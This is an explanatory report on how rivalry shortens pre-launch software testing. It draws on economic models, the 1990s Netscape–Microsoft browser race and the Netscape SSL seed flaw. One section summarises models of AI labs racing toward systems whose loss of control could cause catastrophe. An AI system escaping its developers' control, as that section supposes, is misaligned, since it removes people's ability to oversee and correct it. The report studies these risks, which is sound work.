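# Competitive launch pressure and pre-launch testing: browsers, operating systems and AI search assistants

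## What is pre-launch testing, and how could a rival shorten it?

Pre-launch testing is the checking of a software product before the public can use it. Company staff do most of it, and outside experts or a limited group of users may do the rest. The aim is to find faults before they harm anyone and while they are still fairly cheap to fix. But testing takes weeks or months, and a company that expects a rival to ship a similar product soon may not want to wait that long. Netscape and Microsoft were in that position during the browser competition of the 1990s, and so were Microsoft and Google when they launched AI search assistants in 2023. It is hard to establish whether rivalry reduced testing in such cases, partly because a company can do less testing in the same number of days.

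A vulnerability is a fault that an attacker can use to make software do what it should not. In *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2*, a public draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Ogata and colleagues (2025) include insecure settings, wrong assumptions about whom to trust, and outdated risk analysis, as well as coding mistakes. So a program can run exactly as its programmers intended and still be vulnerable. After release, the company can send users a correction, known as a patch. Being able to patch later is a large part of why releasing early can benefit a company, but a patch protects only the people who install it, and only from the day they install it.

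### Kinds of test

In a functional test, the tester works from a description of what the product should do, gives it an input and compares the result with the description. Companies use these tests to find features that are missing or wrong. Choosing the inputs is hard. Chillarege (1999), in *Software Testing Best Practices*, a catalogue of methods from IBM's research division, concedes that it involves "an element of art", because no measure exists of how much a set of functional tests covers. Some faults also depend on how the programmer built the product, which the description leaves out. Black, Guttman and Okun (2021), in *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software*, from NIST, give the example of a program that must handle up to a million items. The programmer uses one method to store up to 100 items and another for more than 100. This makes 99, 100 and 101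 items worth testing, but a tester who has read only the description has no reason to pick those numbers.

Regression tests are tests that the company repeats after every change, including tests for faults it has already fixed. A computer can run thousands of them overnight. They catch changes that break existing functions, but a new feature has no regression tests until somebody writes them.

A security review is a search for weaknesses in the design and the code by people, scanning tools or both. Reviewers can find things that running the program would rarely reveal, such as a password a programmer left in the code. A scanner, however, mostly finds the patterns its makers thought of. For design reviews, Booth and colleagues recommend automated checks or a qualified person who did not work on the design.

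In expert attack, skilled people try to break into the product or make it misbehave. Security staff call this penetration testing, and AI companies usually call it red-teaming. It is good at finding uses that the designers never imagined. The results depend heavily on who the attackers are and how long they have, so finding nothing in two weeks is weak evidence about what a determined criminal could do in a year. Booth and colleagues suggest penetration testing "if resources are available", which makes it an obvious step for a company in a hurry to cut. Fuzzing is a cheaper, related method in which a tool feeds the program huge numbers of generated inputs. Fuzzing tools mostly detect crashes and other gross failures, and miss wrong answers that look normal. Attackers can run the same tools, which Black and colleagues give as a reason to fuzz before release.

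A beta release is an unfinished version that a company gives to outside users to find faults. Large software firms also run internal betas with their own employees. Betas reveal faults caused by unusual hardware or unusual ways of using the software. They are poor at finding vulnerabilities, because ordinary users are not trying to break in, and they help little if the company leaves no time to read the reports and act on them.

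In a staged release, the company ships to a small share of users first and to more as it fixes problems. Booth and colleagues recommend waiting periods between the stages and a way to return users to the previous version. Staging can expose rare faults that laboratory tests would miss. But the first users bear the harm from those faults, and returning to an older version won't recover stolen data. Staging also blurs the line between test and launch. Pre-launch testing here includes releases to a small invited group, but not a "preview" that anyone can download.

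These methods can find faults but cannot show that a product has none, because testers can try every possible input only on very small programs. A passed test shows only that one version worked on one input.

### Testing depth

No company can test everything. In this report, testing depth means how much a test effort could have found. It depends on time, people, coverage and the power to delay the launch.

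The time spent on testing is the easiest part to see from outside. *How Microsoft Builds Software* (Cusumano and Selby, 1997) draws on 38 interviews and two and a half years of observation at the company, ending in mid-1995. Microsoft's projects ended with a stabilization phase, in which developers stopped adding features and only fixed faults before release. Planners also set aside between 20% and 50% of total project time as a buffer for unexpected problems. Without that buffer, such problems would most likely cut into testing, because it comes near the end of the schedule.

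People can partly make up for time. Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues (2019), in *Time Pressure in Software Engineering*, reviewed 102 papers, among them an experiment on manual testing by Mäntylä and Itkonen. Testers in a hurry each found fewer defects than testers with more time, but more per hour. The experimenters calculated that several hurried testers together could find 71% more defects than unhurried ones for the same total effort, at the price of some extra work to weed out duplicate reports. A shorter test period is therefore not always a shallower one. (Microsoft in the 1990s was generous with people, pairing testers with developers one to one.)

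Coverage is the share of the product, and of the ways of using it, that the tests exercise. For code, it can be measured as the percentage of a program's statements that the tests run. Black and colleagues recommend at least 80%, but warn that "very high code coverage guarantees little". High coverage is only a mildly good sign, though low coverage is still a bad one, because tests can run every statement and miss important cases. For example, if a program contains the instruction "if the user is an administrator, show the settings", a single test with an administrator runs every statement in that instruction without checking what an ordinary user sees.

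The remaining part of pre-launch testing is the power to delay a release. A release gate is a check that a product must pass before it ships, run by someone with authority to stop it. Without a gate, testers can only advise. Chillarege traces the practice of setting formal conditions for leaving each stage of development to IBM, and notes that it had gone out of fashion by 1999. Booth and colleagues want one leader or leadership team to answer for each release, and the company to record approvals, rejections and requests for exceptions.

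Competition can make testing less thorough without shortening the schedule, as an invented example shows. A company plans to launch a photo-sharing app on 1 October. It has ten testers and eight weeks, and one full pass through the app takes them two weeks. In the fifth week, a competitor announces a similar app that also handles payments, and the managers decide that theirs must do so too. The developers finish the feature ten days before launch. It changes the login code, which nearly everything else depends on, so most of the earlier test results no longer apply to the version that will ship. The testers have time to check payments hurriedly and do little else. One of them notices that a stranger who guesses the address of a private album can open it. The head of testing asks for another week, but the product manager refuses and schedules the fix for the first patch. The app still gets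 eight weeks and ten testers, but the company has given up coverage of the version it ships and the testers' power to delay its release.

### From a rival's schedule to the testers

Launch pressure is the loss that the people who set the release date expect if they release later than a rival. Because it depends on what they believe, a false rumour about a competitor can raise it, while a real competitor whom nobody takes seriously creates none. Launch pressure can reduce testing depth in several ways.

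A fixed release date can shorten testing, because any overrun in earlier stages comes out of the time left. Kuutila and colleagues found that time pressure shows up most often in quality assurance, the stage just before release. They cite interview-based models of software projects in which hurried developers skip code reviews and tests of the code's individual parts. They also cite a survey of 226 software professionals in which 75% named time pressure as an obstacle to reviews. Teams can keep a fixed date without reducing testing if they can cut something else. Cusumano and Selby describe Microsoft teams cutting features when they fell too far behind, though this was not always possible with operating systems, whose parts are too closely connected. *Reviewing Literature on Time Pressure in Software Engineering and Related Professions* (2017) suggests that softer deadlines, where a late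 feature waits for the next release, might reduce or even remove the effects of time pressure, but that idea had yet to be tested.

In the example above, late features shorten the testing. According to Cusumano and Selby, the set of features in a Microsoft specification could change by 30% or more during development, and the company planned loosely on purpose so that it could respond to competitors. Chillarege lists an idea from Microsoft, "Testing to Help Ship on Demand", which treats testing as a way to take in late changes under market pressure without breaking the product or the schedule. Good regression tests do make late changes safer, but they protect the older part of the product. The newest part, often added in response to the rival, ships with the least testing.

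A company can also take testers off a product. If managers move them to a product that competes with a rival's, the product they leave may be tested less thoroughly even though it has no competitor, and a study of only the competing product would miss this.

Sometimes testers find a problem and someone more senior ships the product anyway. This is ordinary by itself, since large products routinely ship with known faults. The seriousness of the fault and the company's reason for accepting it matter more. Bug counts are a poor guide to either. Microsoft's managers used them to help decide when to ship, but they counted a bug as "resolved" even if, for instance, the team had postponed the fix.

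The last way to shorten pre-launch testing is to have the public do it after launch. The company releases the product to everybody as a beta or preview and learns from what goes wrong. It may learn a great deal, but the checking happens after people have begun to rely on the product, often without having agreed to be testers.

### What would count as evidence

A serious flaw found after launch does not show that competition reduced the testing, because well-tested software has flaws too. A later claim that the team was rushed is not enough either. Kuutila and colleagues excluded papers in which researchers had only suggested time pressure afterwards as a possible reason for a surprising result, and treated such remarks as anecdote. Similar remarks from former employees and journalists deserve the same caution.

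Three kinds of evidence are better. The first is a change in a company's testing after a rival appears, such as a shorter test period or a dropped gate, though other things usually change in the same year. The second is a comparison with a similar firm under less pressure, which helps account for those other changes, but no two firms are quite alike. The third is internal documents, which can show that managers knew of a particular problem and accepted it to meet a date. These come closest to proof, especially if they name the rival, but they are rare. They tend to become public through lawsuits and leaks, so the cases with good documents are probably not typical.

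On balance, time pressure seems to lower quality, but the research doesn't establish whether rivals cause that pressure. Among the quantitative studies that Kuutila and colleagues compared, nine pointed to lower quality under time pressure and three to the opposite, though in two of those three the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A study of projects at one company found no significant rise in defects on the hurried ones. The most common cause of time pressure that the reviewers found was that companies underestimate how long the work will take. They also quote a list of four root causes: an outside "business deadline", long schedules, missing data from earlier projects and managers who cannot defend a cautious estimate. In one survey, the delivery date had affected development in 93% of failed projects, but that figure doesn't show who chose the date or why. Some companies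 create the urgency themselves. In one study in the review, managers at an internet start-up deliberately created a sense of emergency, and the board ended up dismissing valid objections because it valued a fast decision over a right one.

Three other explanations will come up repeatedly. The company may have been too inexperienced to know how to test for the problem. The technology may have been so new that nobody knew how. Black and colleagues list machine learning among the kinds of software that need specialized testing beyond their minimum standards, but they do not describe that testing. Or customers may not have cared about the problem. Cusumano and Selby describe Microsoft's strategy as releasing products that were "good enough" and improving them later. If buyers reward that, a company with no rivals might do the same.

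These explanations lead to somewhat different expectations. If inexperience was to blame, testing should improve with practice even while the competition continues. If the technology was too new, the worst faults should be ones the testers had not foreseen, whereas launch pressure should leave faults they had reported. If customers were indifferent, monopolies should also test little. In practice the causes overlap, and all of them apply to a young company with a new kind of product and a rival close behind.

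## Why can it pay to ship software early and fix it later?

A company can profit from releasing a faulty program early even if it has no rivals, because a patch costs almost nothing to copy. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) models a firm that decides when to release a product and how much to spend on fixing it afterwards. In the model, users are better off getting some products early with many bugs than later with fewer, depending on how much harm the bugs do before the patch arrives and who suffers it.

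### The sell-first model

The firm has a product that works but contains bugs. More testing would remove some of them, but the firm sells nothing until it releases the product. If it releases now, it has to deal with the remaining bugs while people are using the product. To write a patch, engineers must find the cause of the fault, change the code and check that the change breaks nothing else. This takes about as much work for a thousand users as for a million, so a patch that takes $20,000 of work costs $20 per user with a thousand users and two cents per user with a million.

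The gain from releasing software early grows with the number of buyers, while the cost of patching it stays about the same. In a larger market, a firm therefore does best to release earlier, with more bugs, and fix them later.

Unlike a software company, a company that sells washing machines with a faulty door has to repair every machine. If its market doubles, a month's delay costs twice as much, but so do the repairs, so the best release date stays the same. In *Sell First, Fix Later*, market size therefore has no effect on the quality of physical goods. When costs are comparable, a software monopolist releases a product with more bugs than a monopolist selling physical goods, but also spends more on support after the sale.

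More surprisingly, the software monopolist still releases later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. This again seems to be because of market size. A monopolist keeps its price high and so sells to fewer people than would be ideal, and a firm with fewer users gains less from releasing early. If this is right, some of a monopolist's testing is wasted from the users' point of view, since they would rather have the buggier product some months earlier.

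An earlier version of the paper, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003), *Sell First Fix Later*, adds a second firm. The firm whose product customers value more always enters the market earlier than a monopolist would, and its product has more bugs at first. Customers still get more from it, because they can use it sooner and because the firm invests more in patches. Patching and early release also reinforce each other, since a firm that is good at patching can afford to enter earlier. (In real markets, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, did find that competition affects how long vendors take to patch.)

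Competition therefore reduces pre-launch testing in this model, but a monopolist tests too much to begin with. So evidence that a rival made a company test less would not be enough to show that users were worse off.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A product has 100 bugs, and each week of testing removes 10% of those left. (This rule, that testers find bugs in proportion to the number remaining, is common in research on software reliability. August and Niculescu (2013), in *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting on Software*, use it too.) A bug left in at launch costs the firm $20,000 to patch, and each week of delay costs it $100,000. Another week of testing is worth it as long as

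0.1 × bugs left × cost per bug > cost of a week's delay

The first week of testing removes ten bugs and saves $200,000, twice what it costs. Later weeks save less, and testing no longer saves more than it costs once 50 or fewer bugs remain. After six weeks 53 remain, so the firm tests for a seventh week and then ships with about 48.

Then a rival announces a similar product. The managers now expect to lose customers to it, and they put the cost of a week's delay at $160,000. At that cost, another week of testing isn't worthwhile once only 80 bugs remain, so the firm ships after three weeks, with 73 left. Only the launch pressure has changed, not the product, the testers or the cost of a patch.

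So far the firm has ignored its users' losses. Suppose each bug also does $30,000 of harm to users, and the firm must pay for it. The firm's cost per bug rises to $50,000, which makes testing much more attractive.

| Cost of each bug to the firm | Cost of a week's delay | Weeks of testing | Bugs at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 (patch only) | $100,000 (no rival) | 7 | 48 |
| $20,000 (patch only) | $160,000 (rival) | 3 | 73 |
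| $50,000 (patch and user harm) | $100,000 (no rival) | 16 | 19 |
| $50,000 (patch and user harm) | $160,000 (rival) | 11 | 31 |

Having a rival shortens a firm's testing whether or not the firm pays for harm to users. But a firm that pays for this harm and has a rival still tests for longer than a firm that does not pay and has no rival.

The firm may also gain very little by cutting the testing. If it kept to seven weeks despite the rival, the four extra weeks would cost it $640,000 and save about $501,000 in patches. Shipping after three weeks therefore leaves it roughly $139,000 better off, while its users suffer about $752,000 of additional harm. That comparison is a little unfair to the firm because it ignores the value to users of getting the product four weeks sooner. But some of the $160,000 a week is sales that would go to the rival, which is a loss to the firm but not to society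 if the rival's product is just as good.

The same example shows the effect of market size. If the market doubles, a week's delay costs $200,000 without a rival, but a patch still costs $20,000. A firm that pays only for patches would therefore ship at once, with all 100 bugs. Harm to users also doubles, so a firm that had to pay for it would still test for 14 weeks. The case for selling first is thus weaker when bugs do real damage than when they are only a nuisance.

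### Who suffers before the patch arrives

Many bugs are only a nuisance. If a word processor crashes now and then, most people would rather have it this year than wait for a better one. Vulnerabilities are more serious because attackers look for them and can use the same one against every customer. Many customers are also slow to install patches. In May 2017, two months after Microsoft released the relevant patch, the WannaCry attack struck more than 200,000 computers in over 150 countries, locking people's files and demanding a ransom.

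If buyers expect to suffer from bugs, they will pay less for the product, so the firm will bear part of the harm. August and Niculescu include such a harm in their model as lost goodwill, which grows with both the number of bugs and the number of users. Buggy software may also spread more slowly. But the firm loses little goodwill over a fault that it fixes soon after launch, while few people have the product, which is a point in favor of a staged release.

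Early users also help find bugs. August and Niculescu report that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, received 2.5 million crash reports a day. They also quote a 2002 memo in which Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, said error reports had helped the company address 29% of errors involving Windows XP and the programs running on it in the system's first large update. Such reports make early release cheaper, though in August and Niculescu's model a firm that gets more of them sometimes does better to release later. Early users, like beta testers, seldom find vulnerabilities, though.

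Sometimes the harm falls on someone other than the firm or the buyer. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, discusses attacks in which criminals take over many people's computers and use them to flood a website with traffic. He cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might happily spend $100 to protect their own computer, but hardly $1 to stop somebody from using it against Amazon. A software company could therefore charge very little for preventing such attacks. Preventing them would also earn it little goodwill, because the people who suffer are not its customers.

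Anderson's evidence that it matters who pays comes from cash machines. In the United States, if a customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and suffered much more fraud, although they spent more on security than American banks. These were different banking systems, so the burden of proof may not explain the whole gap. Still, the comparison suggests that liability can affect both how much a company spends on security and how well it spends it.

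Even if the company had to pay, more testing might not be the best remedy. Anderson imagines a program with a million bugs, each of which turns up on average once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one. A defender who tests for 10 million hours a year finds about 10,000, or 1% of the total, so the chance that the defender has found the attacker's bug is only about 1%. (Anderson gives 100,000 and 10%, but these don't follow from his other figures, and the correction strengthens his point.) In the example above, a week of testing removed 10% of all bugs. If a whole year removes only 1% of the bugs that attackers could use, delaying a launch for general testing adds little security. Anderson thinks that better tools might help more, such as a compiler (the program that turns source code into something a computer can run) that removes a whole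 class of faults.

### Network effects, lock-in and hidden quality

The sell-first model explains why a company might release early. Anderson's paper adds reasons why releasing after a rival can cost a software company so much.

A program is often more useful the more people use it, which economists call a network effect. Software developers who expected the PC to outsell the Mac wrote for the PC first, and those programs led more people to buy PCs. The first copy of a program may also cost millions to produce and later copies almost nothing, which gives a large seller a big advantage. Customers who have bought compatible programs and learned to use them are locked in because switching is costly. Anderson argues that these conditions tend to produce a single dominant firm, so it is "extremely important to get into markets quickly". In the example, a week's delay costs more than a week's sales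 because a customer who chooses the rival may stay with it for years.

Anderson describes the "Microsoft philosophy" as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". On this view, it is a rational response to the market, although cynics had blamed it on a moral failing of Bill Gates.

Network effects also influence what a company builds. A company that wants to dominate has to attract outside developers, and strict security makes their work harder. Anderson explains the weak security of Windows 95 and 98 this way. Windows NT had controls on what each program could do, but most programs ran with an administrator's powers, so the controls were often irrelevant. Longer pre-launch testing would not have changed this, because Microsoft had chosen the design. Competition may therefore lead a company to ship insecure software even if it doesn't shorten its testing.

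Buyers can see a release date much more easily than they can see testing depth, so it is hard for them to punish a firm for shipping early. Anderson compares the situation to George Akerlof's market for used cars. Suppose half the cars are worth $3,000 and half are worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers will offer about $2,000. At that price the owners of the better cars won't sell, so only the worse cars remain and the price falls to $1,000. Similarly, if buyers can't tell a program that had 16 weeks of testing from one that had three, they won't pay more for it, and the firm that tested longer has spent the money for nothing.

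In *Cybersecurity and Platform Competition*, Arce (2019) disputes the idea that one firm will take the whole market. Apple's operating system coexists with Windows and Linux, and Android coexists with iOS. In Arce's model, users choose between two platforms. A larger platform is more useful to them, but its size also affects how exposed it is to attack, partly because attackers choose targets by market share. The platforms then compete partly on security, and both can survive even under the conditions that Anderson lists. Arce also cites a model by other researchers in which the smaller platform competes by offering better security at a lower price.

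Arce is right that these markets did not all end in monopoly, but companies set release dates by what they expect, so one that fears a monopoly will hurry even if none arises. In the model, users can take each platform's security into account when they choose. If Anderson is right that they mostly can't, security will do little to win customers. The two accounts might fit different kinds of buyer, since a large company, unlike a household, can hire experts to compare products.

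### When the vendor runs the software

In the 1990s, browsers and operating systems ran on the customer's own computer. Today vendors often run software, such as search engines and chatbots, on their own servers, and customers use it over the internet. The vendor then bears more of the cost when something goes wrong, so one might expect it to test more.

Choudhary and Zhang (2015), in *Patching the Cloud*, found the opposite in a model that builds on earlier work on release dates and patches. A vendor that runs the software itself does best to release it earlier and with more defects than a traditional vendor would, and it fixes a smaller share of them. It has higher costs from defects but also makes more profit.

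A vendor might bear a larger share of the cost of bugs and still test less, as a change to the worked example shows. Suppose the firm now runs the software itself, which cuts its cost of a patch from $20,000 to $5,000 because it has only its own servers to update, and that it bears $10,000 of the $30,000 of user harm. Its share of the total cost of each bug rises from 40% to 43%, but the amount it pays falls from $20,000 to $15,000. Without a rival, it would test for four weeks instead of seven. It would spend slightly more on bugs, about $984,000 instead of $957,000, because it ships with more of them, but it would save $300,000 in delay. These numbers are also invented, and Choudhary and Zhang's vendor may have other reasons for testing less.

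Here too, more defects are not always worse for society. According to *Patching the Cloud*, a vendor of this kind may leave fewer defects after patching than would be efficient, even though it leaves more than the traditional vendor does. As with the monopolist in the sell-first model, this assumes that a later fix can end the harm.

### Competing AI labs and harm that no patch can undo

In the models above, the firm is still around after launch to fix its software. The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers a race in which it might not be. Several AI labs compete for commercial leadership, and a catastrophe caused by any one of them, such as losing control of its AI, would wipe out what all of them stood to gain.

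Gan's model concerns the speed of development, not pre-launch testing. Each lab sets aside a fixed 5% of its computing power for safety research and decides how to split the rest between making its AI more capable and serving customers. The race lasts from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The danger rises with capability and the pace of progress, and falls as safety knowledge builds up over time. A slower lab knows more about safety when it reaches each level, but it also spends more months with dangerous systems. If nobody learned anything about safety in the meantime, slowing down would only add to the risk.

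How much must another month of delay reduce the risk before a lab accepts it? Gan calls this amount the lab's hurdle and measures it in cumulative hazard, which is the monthly risk added up over the whole race. For one of N competing labs, the hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan sets r, the cost of waiting a month for future profits, at 0.25%, and π, the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner, at one half. κ is how strongly a head start improves a lab's chance of winning. At Gan's value of 0.075, a lab a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins 55% of the time instead of a third.

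If a common rule set the same speed for every lab, the hurdle would be only r, or 0.25%. All the labs would finish together, so none could win the prize by hurrying, and the damage to all of them would count. A lab that chooses its own speed counts only the damage to its own stake. With three labs, that is a third of the total, so it requires three times the reduction in risk, or 0.75%. The prize it could take from its rivals adds another 7.5 percentage points, which brings the hurdle to about 8.3%, or 33 times the hurdle under the common rule.

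Gan's first proposition is that competing labs go faster than they would choose to go together, provided that a month's delay becomes more valuable the faster they are going. In the main calculation, three competing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while under the common rule they take 69 months with a 6% chance. That rule would nearly stop capability research, leaving it 0.06% of computing power. If the rule could delay the labs by at most a year, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47%.

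The second proposition is that each lab races harder when there are more labs, because each takes a smaller share of the damage into account and has more rivals to take the prize from. The hurdle is 5.0% with two labs, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. This assumes that an extra lab does not add to the total danger at a given speed. If each lab does add danger, individual labs may slow down as others join, although the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

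The third proposition, on openness, is that if every lab published its findings on capability immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and keep some work secret, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

A lab that slows down alone reduces the risk much less. If one of three labs adopts the pace of the common rule, its rivals slow down only partly, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. When Gan instead raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25%, the risk falls to about 54%, but the labs also raise their research share from 50% to 75%. This safety requirement is the closest the model comes to a rule on testing depth, and the result suggests that companies might use some of the added safety to go faster.

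These percentages are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that competing labs spend half their computing power on research, and chose κ to produce that share. Most of the prize's large role in the hurdle follows from this choice, because any speed that the other two forces cannot explain counts as an effect of the prize. If labs hurry to earn income from customers, which the model leaves out, that speed would also be attributed to the prize.

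The prize's share of the difference in risk is also uncertain. Removing the prize first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule, but removing it after making each lab count all the damage from its own research closes only 39%. The average of the two falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, so the prize is no longer the larger cause. Gan also lists as limits that each lab picks one research share for the whole race, so it can't react when a rival pulls ahead, and that computing power grows at the same rate whatever the labs do.

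Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion. In Tan's model, the winner of a race between two competitors takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe hits both, whoever caused it. Because the possible catastrophe appears in both the leader's and the follower's payoffs, it cancels out when a competitor decides whether to deploy now or wait. Even an enormous danger gives neither of them a reason to wait. In Gan's model, by contrast, a lab that slows down reduces the danger to itself, so it has some reason to be careful. Which model is more realistic depends largely on whether one company's caution makes it safer while its rival carries on.

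Tan proposes sharing the prize, so that companies lose less by coming second, and making whoever deploys an unsafe system pay for the harm it causes. This liability would work much like the additional $30,000 per bug in the worked example. Tan accepts that nobody could enforce it after a catastrophe that ended civilization, but relies on the threat of liability to deter companies beforehand.

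## What did Netscape and Microsoft give up to release browsers faster?

During the browser competition of the 1990s, Netscape employed far fewer testers than Microsoft and added some features too late to test them well. It also released unfinished browsers on the internet about every six weeks, relying on the public for part of the testing. Microsoft had more testers but also shipped browsers with serious vulnerabilities. These are hard to blame on hurried testing, because several of the worst came from design decisions or the lack of a security review, and a few more weeks of ordinary testing would probably not have caught them.

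### The releases from 1994 to 1997

Marc Andreessen and Eric Bina wrote Mosaic, the first widely popular browser, at a University of Illinois research center in 1993. In April 1994 Andreessen co-founded the company that became Netscape, and Microsoft decided to add a browser to Windows 95. Netscape was much quicker. It released its first public beta on 13 October, according to *Mosaic Netscape version 0.9 beta*, and Netscape (1994) announced the finished Navigator 1.0 nine weeks later.

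Microsoft licensed Mosaic's technology rather than write a browser from scratch. It released the second version of Internet Explorer only three months after the first. *Browser Wars*, in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, calls the second version "hasty" and reports that Netscape took it as a sign of aggression and quickly began revising Navigator.

| Date | Netscape | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
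| December 1994 | Navigator 1.0 | |
| First half of 1995 | Navigator 1.1 | |
| August 1995 | | Internet Explorer 1.0 |
| October 1995 | First betas of Navigator 2.0 | |
| November 1995 | | Internet Explorer 2.0 |
| Early 1996 | Navigator 2.0 | |
| August 1996 | Navigator 3.0 | Internet Explorer 3.0 |
| June 1997 | Communicator 4.0 (Navigator with other programs) | |
| Late 1997 | | Internet Explorer 4.0 |

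Navigator had about 80% of the market in 1996. By August 1999 Internet Explorer had 76%, helped by Microsoft including it free with Windows, according to *The rise of Chrome* (Tamary and Feitelson, 2015). The judge in the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft found that the company had spent more than $100 million a year on the browser from 1995. Microsoft had five or six developers working on it at the start of 1995 and more than a thousand by 1999, according to the extract in HackerNoon's *microsoft was developing competitive web browsing software*.

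### How Netscape tested its browser

In 1997 and 1998, Michael Cusumano, who co-wrote the earlier study of Microsoft, and David Yoffie of Harvard Business School interviewed more than 40 managers and engineers at Netscape and Microsoft. They published their findings in October 1999.

Netscape and Microsoft each combined their developers' work into a new version of the program every day, called a daily build, so that they quickly noticed when changes conflicted. At Netscape, a browser project took about six weeks to reach its first internal release. Up to three public betas followed, about six weeks apart, and then two or three weeks of stabilization. Senior executives reviewed the numbers of open and fixed bugs before deciding whether to ship. This review was a kind of release gate, although the same executives were also under pressure to get the product out.

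Microsoft's stabilization phase was no longer than Netscape's. The companies differed more in how many testers they had. In July 1998 Netscape's browser division had 110 engineers and 50 testers, whereas Microsoft usually paired each developer with a tester. Cusumano and Yoffie thought the two companies had similar numbers of developers on the core of the browser, but Netscape seems to have had about half as many testers as Microsoft, or fewer. Netscape's testers also had more systems to cover. Navigator ran on Windows, the Macintosh and Unix, and one Netscape developer counted about 20 versions of these systems on which the company had to test it, while Internet Explorer at first ran only on Windows.

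Having more testers let Microsoft check code earlier. Before adding a change to the daily build, a Microsoft developer normally made a private copy of the program, ran a quick regression test on it and gave it to the tester paired with them to try. Netscape didn't have enough people to do this. It also had no fixed policy on code review, so some parts of the browser got close scrutiny and others very little. It didn't require a manager to approve every change until around the last beta, when one or two senior developers usually read each change first. Microsoft's code reviews varied too, but Ben Slivka, who managed the first three Internet Explorer projects, said his early teams reviewed code every time someone added it.

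Netscape gained some of its speed without cutting testing. Because it distributed its browser over the internet, it could skip the two months or more that other companies needed to package and ship a product. It could also be fairly relaxed about dates. Managers usually aimed for a three-month window and could leave unfinished features for the next release.

Netscape sometimes added important features late in development. Debby Meredith, who ran browser development at Netscape, said the company decided to add Netcaster when Communicator 4.0 was already three-quarters finished, although it had never been in the specification. Netcaster was a tool for "push" technology, which sends material to a user's computer without the user asking for each page. Microsoft was working on something similar, and Meredith said, "We wanted to preempt them." Netcaster shipped with Communicator in June 1997 and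 performed poorly at first. Microsoft's version, Active Channels, came out with Internet Explorer 4.0, and neither was a commercial success.

Netcaster is good evidence that launch pressure changed a product, since the manager responsible named both the rival and the motive. Cusumano and Yoffie also found that late features in general got much less testing than early ones. A feature added three-quarters of the way through a project might be in only the last beta or two. But the evidence concerns Netcaster's overall quality, and nobody interviewed linked its late arrival to a vulnerability.

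Anyone could download the public betas, which gave Netscape a huge number of testers for very little money. Early release may not have slowed its developers down, either. *Product-Development Practices That Work*, a study of Internet software projects at 17 firms, found no link between giving customers an early version and lower productivity. But users had to put up with bugs. In November 1995 one user, Perry Metzger, complained about the second beta of Navigator 2.0 in a reply to the Netscape engineer Jeff Weinstein (1995). He wrote that every copy he had used was so full of bugs that he had doubts about the security code as well.

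### Encryption keys made from the clock

By then a flaw in Navigator's encryption had been on the front page of the New York Times. In September 1995 Ian Goldberg and David Wagner, two doctoral students at Berkeley, announced that they could break the encryption in about 25 seconds. They explain how in *Randomness and the Netscape Browser* (1996).

Navigator encrypted credit-card numbers and other private data with the Secure Sockets Layer (SSL) protocol. For each connection, the browser chose a secret key, a large random number. Anyone who intercepted the data would have to find the key to read it. In the version for American customers, the key was 128 bits long, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ values, far too many to try.

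But a computer cannot produce truly random numbers by calculation alone. It starts from a number called a seed and scrambles it repeatedly to get other numbers that look random. Someone who knows the method and the seed can get the same numbers. So a few possible seeds can produce only a few possible keys, however long each key is.

Netscape would not say how it chose the seed, so Goldberg and Wagner reverse-engineered the program. Unix gives every running program a process number. They found that Navigator 1.1 for Unix used the time, in seconds and microseconds, along with its own process number and that of the program that had started it. An attacker with an account on the same computer could look up both process numbers with a standard command. A common tool for recording network traffic would show, to within a second, when the browser had made the connection. The attacker then had to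 guess only the microseconds, which had one million possible values.

The attacker could recognize the right seed by using another number, called the challenge, which the browser made from the same seed just before the secret key and sent over the network unencrypted. The attacker could compute the challenge that each of the million seeds would produce and compare it with the real one. The seed that matched also gave the secret key. Trying all one million took about 25 seconds on a workstation of the time. Since a million is roughly 2²⁰, the 128-bit key gave about as much protection as a 20-bit one.

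An attacker without an account on the computer did not know the process numbers but could easily narrow them down. The second number was often 1. Some mail programs also included a recent process number in the messages they returned to senders, so an attacker could email a non-existent user and read the number in the reply. Goldberg and Wagner estimated that even this attack would take only minutes. Netscape confirmed that the Windows and Macintosh versions had the same weakness.

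More functional testing or ordinary beta use would not have revealed this flaw, because the browser encrypted the data, the server decrypted it, and the encrypted data looked random. But a security reviewer who read the code would very likely have noticed it, because the problem was well known. *A history of Netscape/MSIE problems* (Gutmann, 1996) lists several earlier publications on choosing random numbers for encryption, including one from November 1994 with code that Netscape could have used.

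Jim Bidzos, of the security company RSA Data Security, said that he had offered to review Navigator's security before its first release and that Netscape had declined. "They're asking us to review it this time," he added after the flaw became public. If his account is accurate, Netscape gave up pre-launch testing that could well have caught the problem. But Bidzos had a commercial interest in security, and Goldberg and Wagner do not report why Netscape refused. It may have been short of time, may have wanted to keep its code secret, or may have thought the code was good enough.

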